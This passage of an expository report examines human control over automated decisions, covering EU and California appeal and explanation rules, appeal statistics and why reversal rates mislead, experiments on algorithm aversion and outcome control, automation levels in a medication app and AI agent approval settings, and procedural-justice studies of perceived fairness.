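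The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight don't let an applicant ask the overseer to review a decision. Article 86 gives the applicant a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply when a person made the final decision with the system's help, but it doesn't entitle the applicant to a new decision. The applicant could use the explanation to support an appeal under another law.

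The EU has also postponed most of these duties. It adopted the change on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The benefits office's model would fall under the December 2027 date.

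Article 86 is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties, so lawyers may dispute whether people can already use it. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people that a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Without that duty, Article 86 would be of limited use, because someone who doesn't know about the system is unlikely to ask for an explanation of its role. *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, from Digital Policy Alert, lists the Article 26(11) duty among those for which the deal set new dates.

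### Stronger rights for platform workers

A courier whose app suspends his account may lose his income within minutes. The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, gives him more protection than the GDPR does. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) notes in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* that the directive covers decisions that automated systems support as well as those they make. The platform therefore can't avoid a review by having an employee press "approve".

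The courier can ask for an explanation and speak to a contact person who has the competence, training and authority to discuss the decision. He can also request a review, and the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it, or compensate him if correction is impossible.

Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or to do something equally damaging, even if the person affected doesn't request it. The directive also protects staff who oversee automated systems from being dismissed or disciplined for overriding them, which addresses one reason reviewers hesitate to do so.

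These rights depend on national laws and partly on the GDPR. Ponce Del Castillo warns that weakening the GDPR could leave workers with less information and evidence when they try to use the directive's protections, even though it would not repeal them.

### Can a business offer an appeal instead of an opt-out?

California's rules on automated decision-making technology generally let consumers opt out of its use, but a business doesn't have to offer this if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer. The rules cover decisions about financial services, housing, education, work and healthcare in which technology replaces or substantially replaces a human. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

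The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, must consider the information the consumer provides and must have the authority to change the decision. The business must explain how to appeal and make the process easy. The rules do not require the reviewer to be independent of the business.

These options can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose a landlord's screening software wrongly rejects a woman because she shares a name with somebody who was evicted. If she had opted out, a person would have looked at her application while the flat was still available. If she can only appeal, she may win two weeks later, after somebody else has moved in. For a loan she doesn't need immediately, an appeal might protect her almost as well and spare other applicants a slower process.

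Under these rules, an employer can use software to assess whether applicants could do a job, and a college can use it to assess applicants for a course, without offering an opt-out or an appeal. This exception applies only if the software is used solely for that assessment, works for its purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully. A similar exception covers allocating work and setting pay. The rules also don't apply to public bodies, such as a benefits office in California, and other privacy laws govern much of the data that banks and hospitals hold.

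### What happens when people appeal

Medicare Advantage has unusually good records of appeals. Under this scheme, private insurers provide coverage for people in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. The insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning that they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. In 2023 they decided nearly 50 million of these requests and refused 3.2 million (6.4%) in full or in part, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation.

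Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.7% of those refusals, or about 374,000. Of these appeals, 81.7%, or about 306,000, succeeded at least partly. The figures don't show how often software recommended the refusal. Federal rules require a doctor or other suitable professional to review a refusal made on medical grounds before the insurer issues it, so such refusals should not be fully automated.

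Online platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year and automate many of them. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can complain to a platform that has removed their content or suspended their account, and the platform must not settle the complaint by automated means alone. The European Commission has reported that users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions since 2024, a small share of the total, and that platforms reversed about 30% of those challenged, or nearly 50 million. These figures combine automated and human decisions, so they can't be used to tell which were wrong more often.

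The people who appeal are not a random sample of those affected, so the outcomes of their appeals do not show that most of the insurers' refusals were wrong or that the platforms were much more accurate.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose the benefits office sends 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong. Suppose also that 20% of people wrongly refused appeal, compared with 2% of those rightly refused, because they have more reason to. That makes 20 + 18 = 38 appeals. A perfect reviewer would reverse the 20 wrong refusals among them, so the reversal rate would be 53%.

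The reversal rate greatly overstates the error rate, which was only 10%. But the appeal record doesn't fully reflect the harm either, because 80 people remain wrongly refused.

The same record could also come from a much better office. The table compares the original example with three variations, all with perfect reviewers.

| Situation | Wrong refusals | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate | Errors left |
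|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 38 | 20 | 53% | 80 |
| Better model, and more of the wrongly refused appeal | 50 | 38 | 20 | 53% | 30 |
| Appealing is very difficult | 100 | 6 | 5 | 83% | 95 |
| Everyone appeals | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |

In the second row, 40% of the wrongly refused and about 2% of the others appeal. An outsider who saw only the appeals could not tell this office from the first, although it makes half as many mistakes. In the third row, a complicated form deters nearly everyone whose case isn't overwhelming, so this office has the highest reversal rate even though its appeals help the fewest people. A manager told to lower that rate could do so by encouraging hopeless appeals.

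Appeal outcomes can put only very wide limits on the error rate of the original decisions. In Medicare Advantage, about 10% of all refusals in 2023 were successfully appealed, and about 2% were appealed without success. Nobody reviewed the rest, so even if reviewers decided every appeal correctly, anywhere from 10% to 98% of the refusals could have been wrong.

Checking a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, can narrow this range. The inspector general of the US health department did this in a 2022 report, using 250 prior authorisation refusals that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019. The report estimated that 13% of such refusals were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. If the rate was similar in 2023, treating the 82% reversal rate as an error rate would overstate the share of wrong refusals about sixfold.

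The comparison is rough, because the years and insurers differ. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong given the information available. A doctor may have left out a test result and sent it with the appeal, in which case both of the insurer's decisions were right. An office should record these cases separately, since the remedy is a better form or an earlier telephone call, not necessarily a better model.

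### Who appeals?

In the original example, the 100 wrongly refused applicants might include 50 who are confident with official letters and 50 who struggle to read them. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second appeal, a reviewer who decides every appeal correctly will reverse 15 refusals in the first group and five in the second. This leaves 35 people wrongly refused in the first group and 45 in the second. The gap comes from the different appeal rates, since the model wrongly refused the same number of people in each group.

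The people least likely to appeal may also be those who most need the money. Someone who is ill or looking for somewhere to sleep has little time to collect pay slips. In Medicare Advantage, doctors can appeal for their patients and know what evidence insurers expect, but nearly nine in ten refusals still went unchallenged. Some of those patients presumably accepted the refusal, chose another treatment or had their doctor submit a new request, so the low appeal rate doesn't measure how many gave up.

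Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people are more likely to accept automated authority if they can get a "credible second look", which requires accessible challenges, impartial review and effective remedies. Timelines should be published, and remedies should correct rules as well as individual results. His argument concerns whether people regard power as rightful, so it doesn't establish how many errors such a procedure would find. Even a good appeal system may not satisfy people who reject an organisation's authority to make the rules. Abiri makes this criticism of platforms, whose court-like appeal bodies can improve how they moderate speech without justifying how much power they have over it.

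### Reviewing refusals without waiting for an appeal

If many wrongly refused people never appeal, an office could review every refusal without waiting for a request. At half an hour each, as before, the 1,000 refusals would take all 500 hours of reviewing time over that period. Reviewing only the 38 appeals would take 95 hours, even at two and a half hours each.

With perfect reviewers, the appeals and automatic review take similar amounts of time per corrected mistake. The appeals correct 20 mistakes at 4.75 hours each, and automatic review corrects 100 at five hours each. Half-hour reviews would probably miss some mistakes. If they found only 60 of the 100, each correction would take a little over eight hours, but three times as many people as under the appeals would get the benefit they were owed. The comparison therefore depends on how often real reviewers find errors, and a later section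 covers the evidence.

Automatic review is also weak when the reviewer sees only the record the model used, because the reviewer will probably miss a wrong income figure that an appeal would have exposed. Warning the applicant before the refusal takes effect, as in a veto period, would help, provided that a caseworker reviews the case whether or not the applicant replies.

Some laws already require a human to act without a request when the harm could be serious. The Platform Work Directive does so for account suspensions, and US rules do so for refusals of treatment on medical grounds. In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that rejects an appeal must also forward the case to an independent reviewer, so the patient doesn't have to appeal again. This helps patients who would have given up after their first appeal failed, but not the large majority who never appealed.

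An office that can't review every decision could start with refusals that would stop somebody's only income, then review a random sample of the rest. Reviewers who made no errors would find about 20 mistakes in a sample of 200 from the 1,000 refusals, and could estimate the 10% error rate to within roughly four percentage points.

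## Whether control makes people trust and use a system

Another reason for organisations to give people control over an automated system is that people may then be more willing to use it. In most experiments on this, participants act as operators who make forecasts with a model's help, and their decisions don't affect anyone else's benefits or loan.

The best-known experiments are in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Cheng and Chouldechova later used the same main title for their own study. Dietvorst and colleagues' working paper reports four studies, while the version that *Management Science* accepted reports three. Studies 3 and 4 in the working paper are Studies 2 and 3 in the accepted version. The results below come from the accepted version, apart from some details that only the working paper gives.

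### Choosing between a model and one's own judgement

The 288 participants in Study 1, which took place in a university laboratory, estimated how 20 real high school students had done on a standardised maths test. For each student they saw nine pieces of information and gave a percentile, roughly the percentage of test takers who scored lower. A statistical model built from data on thousands of students estimated the same percentiles from the same information. Participants knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

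Participants earned a $5 bonus if their estimates were, on average, within five percentiles of the truth. The bonus fell by $1 for each further five percentiles of error, and anyone off by more than 25 percentiles got nothing. Before starting, most participants had to choose whether the model's estimates or their own would determine the bonus. Those who rejected the model did not see its estimates.

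The researchers varied how much control participants had over the model's estimates. If they chose to use the model, some participants had to accept all 20 estimates unchanged. Others could move every estimate by up to ten percentiles, or change ten of the 20 by any amount. The remaining participants were not given this choice. They all saw the model's estimates and could use them as much as they liked.

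Only 32% of participants chose the model when they couldn't change its estimates, compared with 73% of those who could change ten estimates and 76% of those who could adjust every estimate by up to ten percentiles. People used this control fairly sparingly. Those who could adjust every estimate moved them by 4.7 percentiles on average, and the working paper reports that only 39% of those who could change ten estimates used all ten changes.

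Participants with some control also made smaller errors and earned more. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to how often each group chose the model, since people who couldn't change it were no worse at forecasting.

These choices measure reliance and don't show that people trusted the model more. Participants also rated their confidence in the model, but the researchers found no interesting differences between the groups in this study or the similar one that followed. Someone might doubt the model but still choose it because they can correct the estimates that look most wrong.

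The working paper describes another study, in which 1,040 people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small paid tasks. Control again made people much more likely to choose the model, but it didn't always make them more accurate. Of those who could change ten estimates by any amount, 77% chose the model, compared with 47% of those who could change none. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate. Some of those who chose the model changed its estimates a lot, and those who rejected it forecast unusually badly.

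### How little control is enough?

If people want control so that they can correct the model's errors, they should prefer having more room to adjust its estimates. The researchers tested this with 816 people on MTurk, again using the student test scores. Some could adjust the estimates by up to ten percentiles, some by up to five, and some by only two.

When participants could not adjust the model's estimates, 47% chose to use it. When they could adjust them by up to ten, five or two percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, and the differences between these three shares were not statistically significant. The model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so an adjustment of two percentiles could remove at most about 11% of an error of that size. Participants adjusted the estimates by an average of 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles, which is between half and two-thirds of what each limit allowed.

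Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result, but not necessarily more. This is a reasonable reading for limits between two and ten percentiles, though they acknowledge that a limit of one or 20 might have produced a different result. Each participant also learned of only one limit, so those allowed two percentiles did not know that others were allowed more. A caseworker who knew that her colleagues had five times as much discretion might be less satisfied.

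People also seem more willing to use another person's estimates when they can adjust them. In another experiment with about 2,000 people, the ability to adjust estimates by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm from 46% to 69%. When the estimates came from another person, it raised the share from 21% to 41%. People may therefore dislike committing to any imperfect forecast they can't change. A caseworker might be just as reluctant to accept binding advice from a colleague as from an algorithm.

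### After people have seen the errors

In these experiments, people chose before they had used the model or learned how well they had done. An office would want staff to keep using a model after it had made mistakes, when earlier research found people most reluctant to use one. The paper's last study, with 818 people on MTurk, therefore had two rounds of ten forecasts.

In the first round, participants could not choose their method. Half had to use the model's estimates unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to ten percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. Participants who could not change the estimates were less satisfied with the method than those who could, and limiting the adjustments left participants about as satisfied as letting them adjust freely.

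Participants then learned their average error and chose a method for the second round. They could use the model unchanged, use only their own judgement, or adjust the model's estimates. In every group, more than 80% chose to use the model in some way. Of those who could adjust the estimates in the first round, 30% now chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it unchanged.

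So having had control seems to have made people more willing to give it up. They also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves, which is the paper's best evidence that control affects trust. But Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that something else may have contributed to the difference. People who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they never found out how inaccurate their own judgement was.

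The working paper also claimed that control made people more tolerant of errors. After participants learned their results, satisfaction fell significantly only among those who had been unable to adjust the model. The accepted version dropped this claim because participants had also read about two other methods just before giving the later rating, and some may have become less satisfied because they preferred one of those methods.

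The adjustments themselves did little to improve accuracy. In the first round, the unchanged model was significantly more accurate than free adjustment and about as accurate as limited adjustment. The table shows the average errors in the second round, when people chose their own method.

| Method in the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model adjusted by up to ten percentiles | 17.9 |
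| Model unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own judgement only | 24.5 |

These differences could partly be due to better forecasters choosing different methods. However, the researchers decided which kind of adjustment each person could choose, and people offered the limited kind did better overall. The main argument for limited control is therefore that people accept it and it reduces accuracy only slightly. If an office could require staff to use the model unchanged, its forecasts might be just as good, but its staff would probably be less happy.

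### Is control more persuasive than an explanation?

Participants in these experiments knew almost nothing about how the model reached its estimates. If they wanted to change it mainly because they didn't understand it, an explanation might work as well as control.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* with 280 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Participants made 20 predictions of how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, using facts such as the temperature, weather and time of day. They could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. The true number could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 and averaged 190. The model's predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average.

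Some participants could use the model's predictions only as given, some could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles, and some could use them freely. About half of all participants also saw how the model worked. It was a generalised additive model, which adds together a separate contribution from each input. These participants therefore saw a graph for each input, such as one showing how the predicted number of rentals rose or fell with temperature.

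As in the earlier experiments, participants were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its predictions. Of those who could not change the predictions, 51.1% chose the model, compared with 73.9% of those who could adjust them by up to 50. Seeing the graphs made little difference, as 63.9% of participants who saw them chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not.

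| Experiment | Chose a model they could not change | Chose a model they could change within limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, test scores (288 people) | 32% | 73–76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, airline passengers (1,040 people) | 47% | 75–77% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, test scores (816 people) | 47% | 68–71% |
| Bohlen and colleagues, bicycle rentals (280 people) | 51% | 74% |

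The transparency result is weaker evidence than it may seem. The difference of about four percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, so the graphs could have had a moderate effect in either direction. The experiment also tested only one kind of explanation, general graphs that participants saw before they knew they would have to choose. Bohlen and colleagues did not measure whether participants had studied the graphs. An explanation of why the model made a particular prediction might be more persuasive.

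The average error was 128.3 bicycles for people who could not change the model, 109.5 for those who could make limited adjustments and 100.0 for those who could use it freely. The last two did not differ significantly. People who saw the graphs had smaller errors than those who did not (108.8 compared with 115.9), but this difference was not significant either.

All of these averages are worse than the model's error of about 80, so most people would have done better to accept its predictions. But 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them could see its predictions. Some people can apparently improve on a model by combining its prediction with their own judgement, although with this many participants, some would also have beaten it by luck.

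### Choosing the algorithm or its inputs

These experiments tested only outcome control. Cheng and Chouldechova also tested process control by letting some participants choose the algorithm used to train the model and others change which inputs the model used.

Choosing the algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but changing the inputs did not. Combining process control with outcome control did not detectably reduce aversion more than either kind did alone. This fits the finding that people who could adjust the model's output by up to ten percentiles were not detectably more willing to use it than people limited to two.

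It is surprising that choosing inputs had no effect. A caseworker probably has useful views on whether a benefits model should use last year's tax record or last month's pay slip, but is much less likely to have a view on which training algorithm to use. The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt that people's willingness to use a model depends on how useful their control is. Consulting caseworkers about inputs could still make the model better.

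Cheng and Chouldechova also repeated the earlier test of outcome control and only partly confirmed its results. They ran their experiments on both MTurk and Prolific, and warn that online studies of how people work with algorithms can be hard to reproduce. Inattentive participants may be one reason, because a limit on adjustments can't affect someone who hasn't read about it. In the 816-person study, Dietvorst and colleagues turned away 107 people who failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions. Bohlen and colleagues excluded 20 of the 300 people they recruited.

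Some control over forecasts probably makes people more willing to use a model. Several experiments with different tasks found large effects, and Sele and Chugunova also found higher uptake with a human in the loop. The size of the effect in any particular workplace is much harder to predict, because none of these experiments followed professionals using a model in their daily work.

### How much is control worth to people?

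People may like having control but be willing to give it up for a better result. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, measured this trade-off in three experiments. The abstract gives 841 participants, but the three samples in the paper (211, 210 and 210) add up to 631.

Each participant compared an algorithm with a human expert and rated which one they would choose, from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). For both the algorithm and the expert, the researchers independently varied control (the participant had either the final say or no influence on the decision) and benefit (high or low). This let them separate the value of control from any general dislike of algorithms.

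In one experiment, participants imagined investing 10% of their monthly income, with an expected return of either 3% or 21%. In another, participants had £1 of real money to invest, with the same two possible returns. The last experiment concerned an imaginary dating service whose matches were either 75% or 95% accurate. The table shows how far the average rating moved towards the algorithm when the algorithm offered each feature.

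| Decision | Higher benefit | Final say |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary investment | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Investment of £1 | 2.0 points | No significant effect |
| Imaginary dating service | 1.3 points | 1.7 points |

The researchers conclude that how much control matters depends on the context. They found no significant preference for the human in either investment experiment, and only a slight one for dating. This is good evidence that people don't always reject a decision because a machine made it.

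It is less clear that people care more about control over dating than over money. A return of 21% is seven times a return of 3%, while the less accurate dating service was still right three times out of four. A smaller gap between the returns might have made control seem more important. In the experiment with real money, the higher return was worth only 18 pence more than the lower one, and participants weren't risking their savings. The 210 participants may also have been too few to detect a small effect of control.

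The result seems to conflict with the forecasting experiments, where control mattered a lot even though people were paid for accuracy. One difference is that forecasters who rejected the model could use their own judgement, while the investors had to hand the decision to either an algorithm or an expert. Another is that the investors could only approve or cancel the investment, which is little use to someone who expects it to be profitable, while forecasters could change part of an estimate and keep the rest.

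The participants were also closer to decision subjects than the forecasters were, because the decisions concerned their own money or relationships. But people applying for benefits usually can't choose who decides, or trade their right to a review for a higher payment. These experiments show what people might give up if they had a choice, not what applicants would accept from a benefits office.

### Confirmation, undo or full automation

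The experiments on forecasts varied how much people could change a result, but not the level of automation. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared three levels, using a prototype that recognises medicine at home and records when someone takes it.

At the lowest level, the user started the recognition and confirmed the result before the system recorded it. At the middle level, the user started the process, but the system recorded the dose at once and let the user undo this. At the highest level, the system started and completed routine recording itself, with no confirmation or routine undo, but it still warned people about the wrong medicine.

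Participants tried all three levels with empty containers or placebos. At each level, they took a dose on time, responded to a reminder about a late one, and selected the wrong medicine. The researchers varied the order of the levels to limit the effects of practice and tiredness. They collected 53 questionnaires, but the comparisons include only the 32 people who completed all three levels, or 27 for some questions.

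| Measure | Confirm first | Act, with undo | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ranked it first (of 32) | 12 | 17 | 3 |
| Trust and reliance (out of 5) | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Autonomy and control (out of 5) | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Safety and reassurance (out of 5) | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
| Overall satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.06 | 4.31 | 3.22 |
| Interruption (higher means more) | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |

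Full automation did worst on every measure in the table except interruption. The trust score fell much less than the scores for control, safety and satisfaction, and the only statistically significant difference in trust was between undo and full automation. The trust score also included a question about double-checking the system's output, so it partly measures whether people thought they were relying on the system appropriately. The study is therefore better evidence that people disliked full automation than that they distrusted it.

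The results also show a gap in the ten-level scale, which covers whether a person learns of an action but not whether she can reverse it. Both automatic versions recorded the dose and then informed the user, so both would be at level 7, yet 17 people preferred the version with undo and only three preferred the one without it. Undo may not explain all of this preference, because full automation also removed the user's role in starting the process.

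Some of the 11 older adults whom You and Zhou interviewed preferred full automation. They had poor memory, weak eyesight or shaking hands, or relied on their family to monitor their medication. Pressing a small button to confirm each dose gave them another task to remember and perform. Requiring every user to confirm doses could therefore make the system hardest to use for those who most need help.

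You and Zhou suggest setting the level of automation according to how routine an action is and how serious a mistake would be. Routine actions could be automatic, with clear feedback if they are low-risk and immediate undo or review if the consequences are more serious. Rare, high-risk actions would need confirmation first. This seems sensible, since a user can remove a mistaken entry from a medication record but can't undo a dose she has already swallowed.

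### What people say they want and what they choose

In the medication study, participants tried each level of automation and then said which they preferred. This is more informative than showing people descriptions, as Jung did with the chatbots for online students. But participants used each version only briefly and took no real medicine. Someone who likes confirming three imaginary doses may tire of confirming real ones after a month.

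The settings people use can be better evidence of how much automation they want than a single survey question. In the driving simulator study by Halin and colleagues, people used adaptive cruise control less when conditions were more complex, which a question about how much automation they liked would have missed. But settings may also reflect the default, an employer's rules or a lack of time, so using a high level of automation doesn't prove that someone wants it.

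AI agents make this problem fairly common. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching files, running commands or sending messages. Approval settings determine whether the software takes a step without asking, asks the user first or refuses. Depending on the product, the user can approve a single action, every action of the same kind, or everything the agent does during a task.

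An agent that asks before every step is at level 5, and one that acts and then reports what it did is at level 7. An agent's level can change many times within one task, because it might search records without asking but need permission to send an email.

Suppose the benefits office used an agent that took 40 steps to prepare each application. At 15 seconds per step, approving them all would take the caseworker ten minutes, and she has only nine for the whole application. She would soon let the agent search records without her approval. That would be a sensible response to her workload, even if she trusted the agent no more than on the first day.

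The share of steps that users approve is also a poor measure of how much control they have. One caseworker might approve all 40 of an agent's steps without reading them. Another might let the agent work without asking for approval, but watch the screen and stop it when it opened the wrong person's file. The records would show 100% approval for the first caseworker and none for the second, although the second had far more influence over what the agent did.

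If users let an agent do more without approval as they gain experience, they may have learned which tasks it does well or grown tired of its requests. The average autonomy users allow could also rise without anyone changing their settings, if those who distrusted the agent stopped using it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, compare similar tasks, and record how often users interrupt the agent as well as how often they approve its actions. Planting occasional errors would help show whether experienced users were supervising the agent more selectively or had stopped checking.

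### When control has little effect on the result

In the 816-person experiment, letting people adjust an estimate by two percentiles raised the share who chose the model by 21 percentage points, even though it gave them very little influence over the result. A manager could therefore misuse control by allowing small adjustments to get staff to accept a model, while keeping nearly all the power over its decisions.

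This control could be even weaker for a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the benefits model scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and the office approves anyone with at least 50. A caseworker who can raise or lower each score by two points can reverse a refusal only if the score is 48 or 49. If only 20 of the month's 1,000 applications score close enough to 50 for her adjustment to matter, she cannot change the other 980 decisions. If an eligible man scored 30 because the office had the wrong income for him, she could not get him approved, but management could still tell him that a caseworker had been able to adjust his score.

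A small amount of control benefits people if it persuades them to rely on a model instead of their own less accurate forecasts. Participants who could adjust the model's estimates by only two percentiles made significantly smaller errors, and earned larger bonuses, than those who could make no changes. The researchers did not mislead participants, who all knew the limit before choosing and had to type out a sentence describing it.

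This reply is convincing for the forecasters, who knew how little they could change and received the bonus themselves. It is weaker for a caseworker. If she relies on the model when it is wrong, most of the harm falls on the applicant, who may lose his benefits, and her satisfaction with the system does not make up for that.

It also assumes that she knows nothing important that the model doesn't. In the student test experiments, participants had the same information as the model, so large changes were likely to worsen estimates. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that larger adjustments may help when people have additional information. The working paper cites research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to forecasts reduced errors but small ones did not help. A limit on adjustment size could therefore prevent the changes that improve forecasts.

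The benefits office would probably do better to let caseworkers change any result completely when they can point to a fact the model did not have. Management could limit changes based only on a general feeling that the score is wrong. To check whether caseworkers had real control, it could count how many of last month's results they would have been able to reverse.

The same concern applies to applicants. In a 2023 poster, Xia, Tomaino and colleagues propose letting people appeal an algorithm's decision to a human as a way to overcome algorithm aversion. Appeals could help people accept accurate decisions and give them a way to correct mistaken ones. But an office could also gain acceptance by offering an appeal that almost never changes anything. Applicants would struggle to detect this unless the office published how often appeals succeeded and had someone independent check a sample of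 the rejected ones.

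## Whether control makes decisions seem fairer

For applicants, control over an automated decision usually means a chance to speak or to get the result changed. Long before computers made many of these decisions, psychologists were studying whether such chances make a procedure seem fair.

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, compared ways of settling disputes in *Procedural Justice* (1975). They distinguished process control, the ability to present one's case, from control over the decision. People tended to prefer procedures in which the two sides controlled the evidence and a neutral third party decided, as in an adversarial trial, and regarded these procedures as fairer even when they lost.

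Suppose a benefits office correctly refuses two applicants because their savings are above the limit. One gets only a letter. The other first speaks to a caseworker, who listens to where the money came from and checks the rule. The second applicant has more reason to accept the refusal, because they know the office considered the fact they thought important. The first may suspect that a telephone call would have changed the decision. Neither can easily check the decision, so the procedure is the best evidence they have of whether it was right.

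This is close to Thibaut and Walker's own explanation, that people value a say because it gives them some influence over the result. In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Allan Lind and Tom Tyler added that a hearing shows people that an authority respects them. If respect also matters, people might value a hearing even when they know it can't change the result, which they would have no reason to do if only influence mattered.

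An experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) supports both explanations. The experimenters set students a work target and asked for their views before setting it, after setting it or not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke only after the target was final still thought it fairer than those who were never asked. So a hearing can make a procedure seem fairer even when it cannot change the decision.

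### Changing how an algorithm divides goods

In a laboratory study, *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) used an algorithm to divide goods among the members of a group according to their preferences. The interface explained which standards of fairness the division met and showed how each person's preferences related to what they received. The group could then adjust the division together.

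Explaining the standards did not by itself make the division seem fairer. Showing the preferences and results raised perceived fairness for some people and lowered it for others. The same information can reassure one person and show another that somebody else did better. Outcome control improved perceived fairness throughout. Participants could move goods to suit circumstances the algorithm had no information about, and they also learned why no division was perfect by trying to improve the one they had.

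This evidence is useful because the decisions affected the participants themselves and their changes counted. However, they had already seen the explanations when they made their changes, so control alone might have had a different effect. They could also negotiate with everyone else affected. A benefits applicant can't negotiate with all the other applicants, and the office couldn't realistically let him set his own award. Usually the most he can do is appeal, and somebody else decides the appeal.

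A group's agreement also doesn't prove that its new division is better. One member may have given up something she needed because she disliked arguing, and an outsider would see only that everyone accepted the result.

### An appeal, an explanation and a human check

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested three safeguards in one experiment. They asked 267 people from Prolific to read about Kim, who applied online for a bank loan and was rejected a few hours later. Everyone saw which ten pieces of information the bank had requested, such as income and credit score. The researchers randomly varied the rest of the description.

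| Safeguard | Versions that participants read |
|---|---|
| Explanation | None, or the weight of each piece of information and the changes that would have led to approval |
| Human oversight | None, or a bank employee checks the decision if the system's confidence is low |
| Appeal | None; Kim can object and add information, and the same system decides again; or a different person makes a new decision from the original information |

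Participants rated two kinds of fairness. Informational fairness covered qualities of what the bank told Kim, such as whether it was thorough and understandable. Procedural fairness was the average of seven ratings, including whether Kim had a voice, whether the process was free of bias and whether Kim could get the decision corrected.

Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness, and appeals raised ratings of procedural fairness, both by a fairly large amount. Participants who rated either kind higher also tended to rate the whole process as fairer, and this link was stronger for procedural fairness. The two types of appeal did about equally well.

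The result for appeals is less impressive than it looks, because most of the improvement came from the question about correcting the decision. People who have just read that Kim can appeal will naturally agree more that Kim can get a decision corrected. The questions about voice and influence are more informative. The table shows the average answers, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

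| Question | No appeal | Appeal with new information | New human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim had influence over the result | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Both types of appeal improved the ratings for voice, but participants still mostly disagreed that Kim had a voice. Review by a new person scored at least as well as the appeal with new information, even though Kim could not tell the new reviewer anything new. Some participants may have seen asking for a review as a way of speaking up, or may not have noticed the restriction. Many wanted Kim to be able to discuss the case with a person, which neither appeal clearly offered.

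The loan study shows that an appeal can improve perceived fairness, but not every appeal does. Yurrita and colleagues cite an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs made people think the decision process was fairer.

### No evidence of an effect

The loan study found no evidence that human oversight made the procedure seem fairer. Average ratings with and without it were almost identical, but this does not rule out an effect.

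One reason is the number of participants. With about 133 people in each half, the margin of error is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person) in either direction. The researchers planned for enough people to detect an effect of about half a standard deviation, so they could easily have missed one a quarter of that size.

They also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It was 7.43, so the data were about seven times as probable if oversight had no effect as under an alternative that allowed effects of various sizes. This is moderate evidence against an effect, rather than just a failure to find one. But it is mainly evidence against fairly large effects, because small ones predict nearly the same data as no effect.

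The experiment also tested only one kind of oversight, a review threshold, under which no employee would have looked at Kim's application if the system was confident about it. Participants may reasonably have thought this did little for Kim. In their comments, 75 of the 267 asked for more human involvement, including people whose version already had some. Others liked automation because it was fast or, they believed, removed human prejudice. Further analysis suggested that oversight slightly lowered ratings for consistency and lack of bias, so its advantages and disadvantages may partly have cancelled out.

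### When a person makes the final decision

A later experiment, in which the human had a larger role, had a very different result. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), 223 people from Prolific read about a city that used AI to look for illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI system evaluated a reported property, and its output determined whether the owner got a warning letter. In the other, the system only flagged the property, and a civil servant evaluated the output and decided whether to send the letter.

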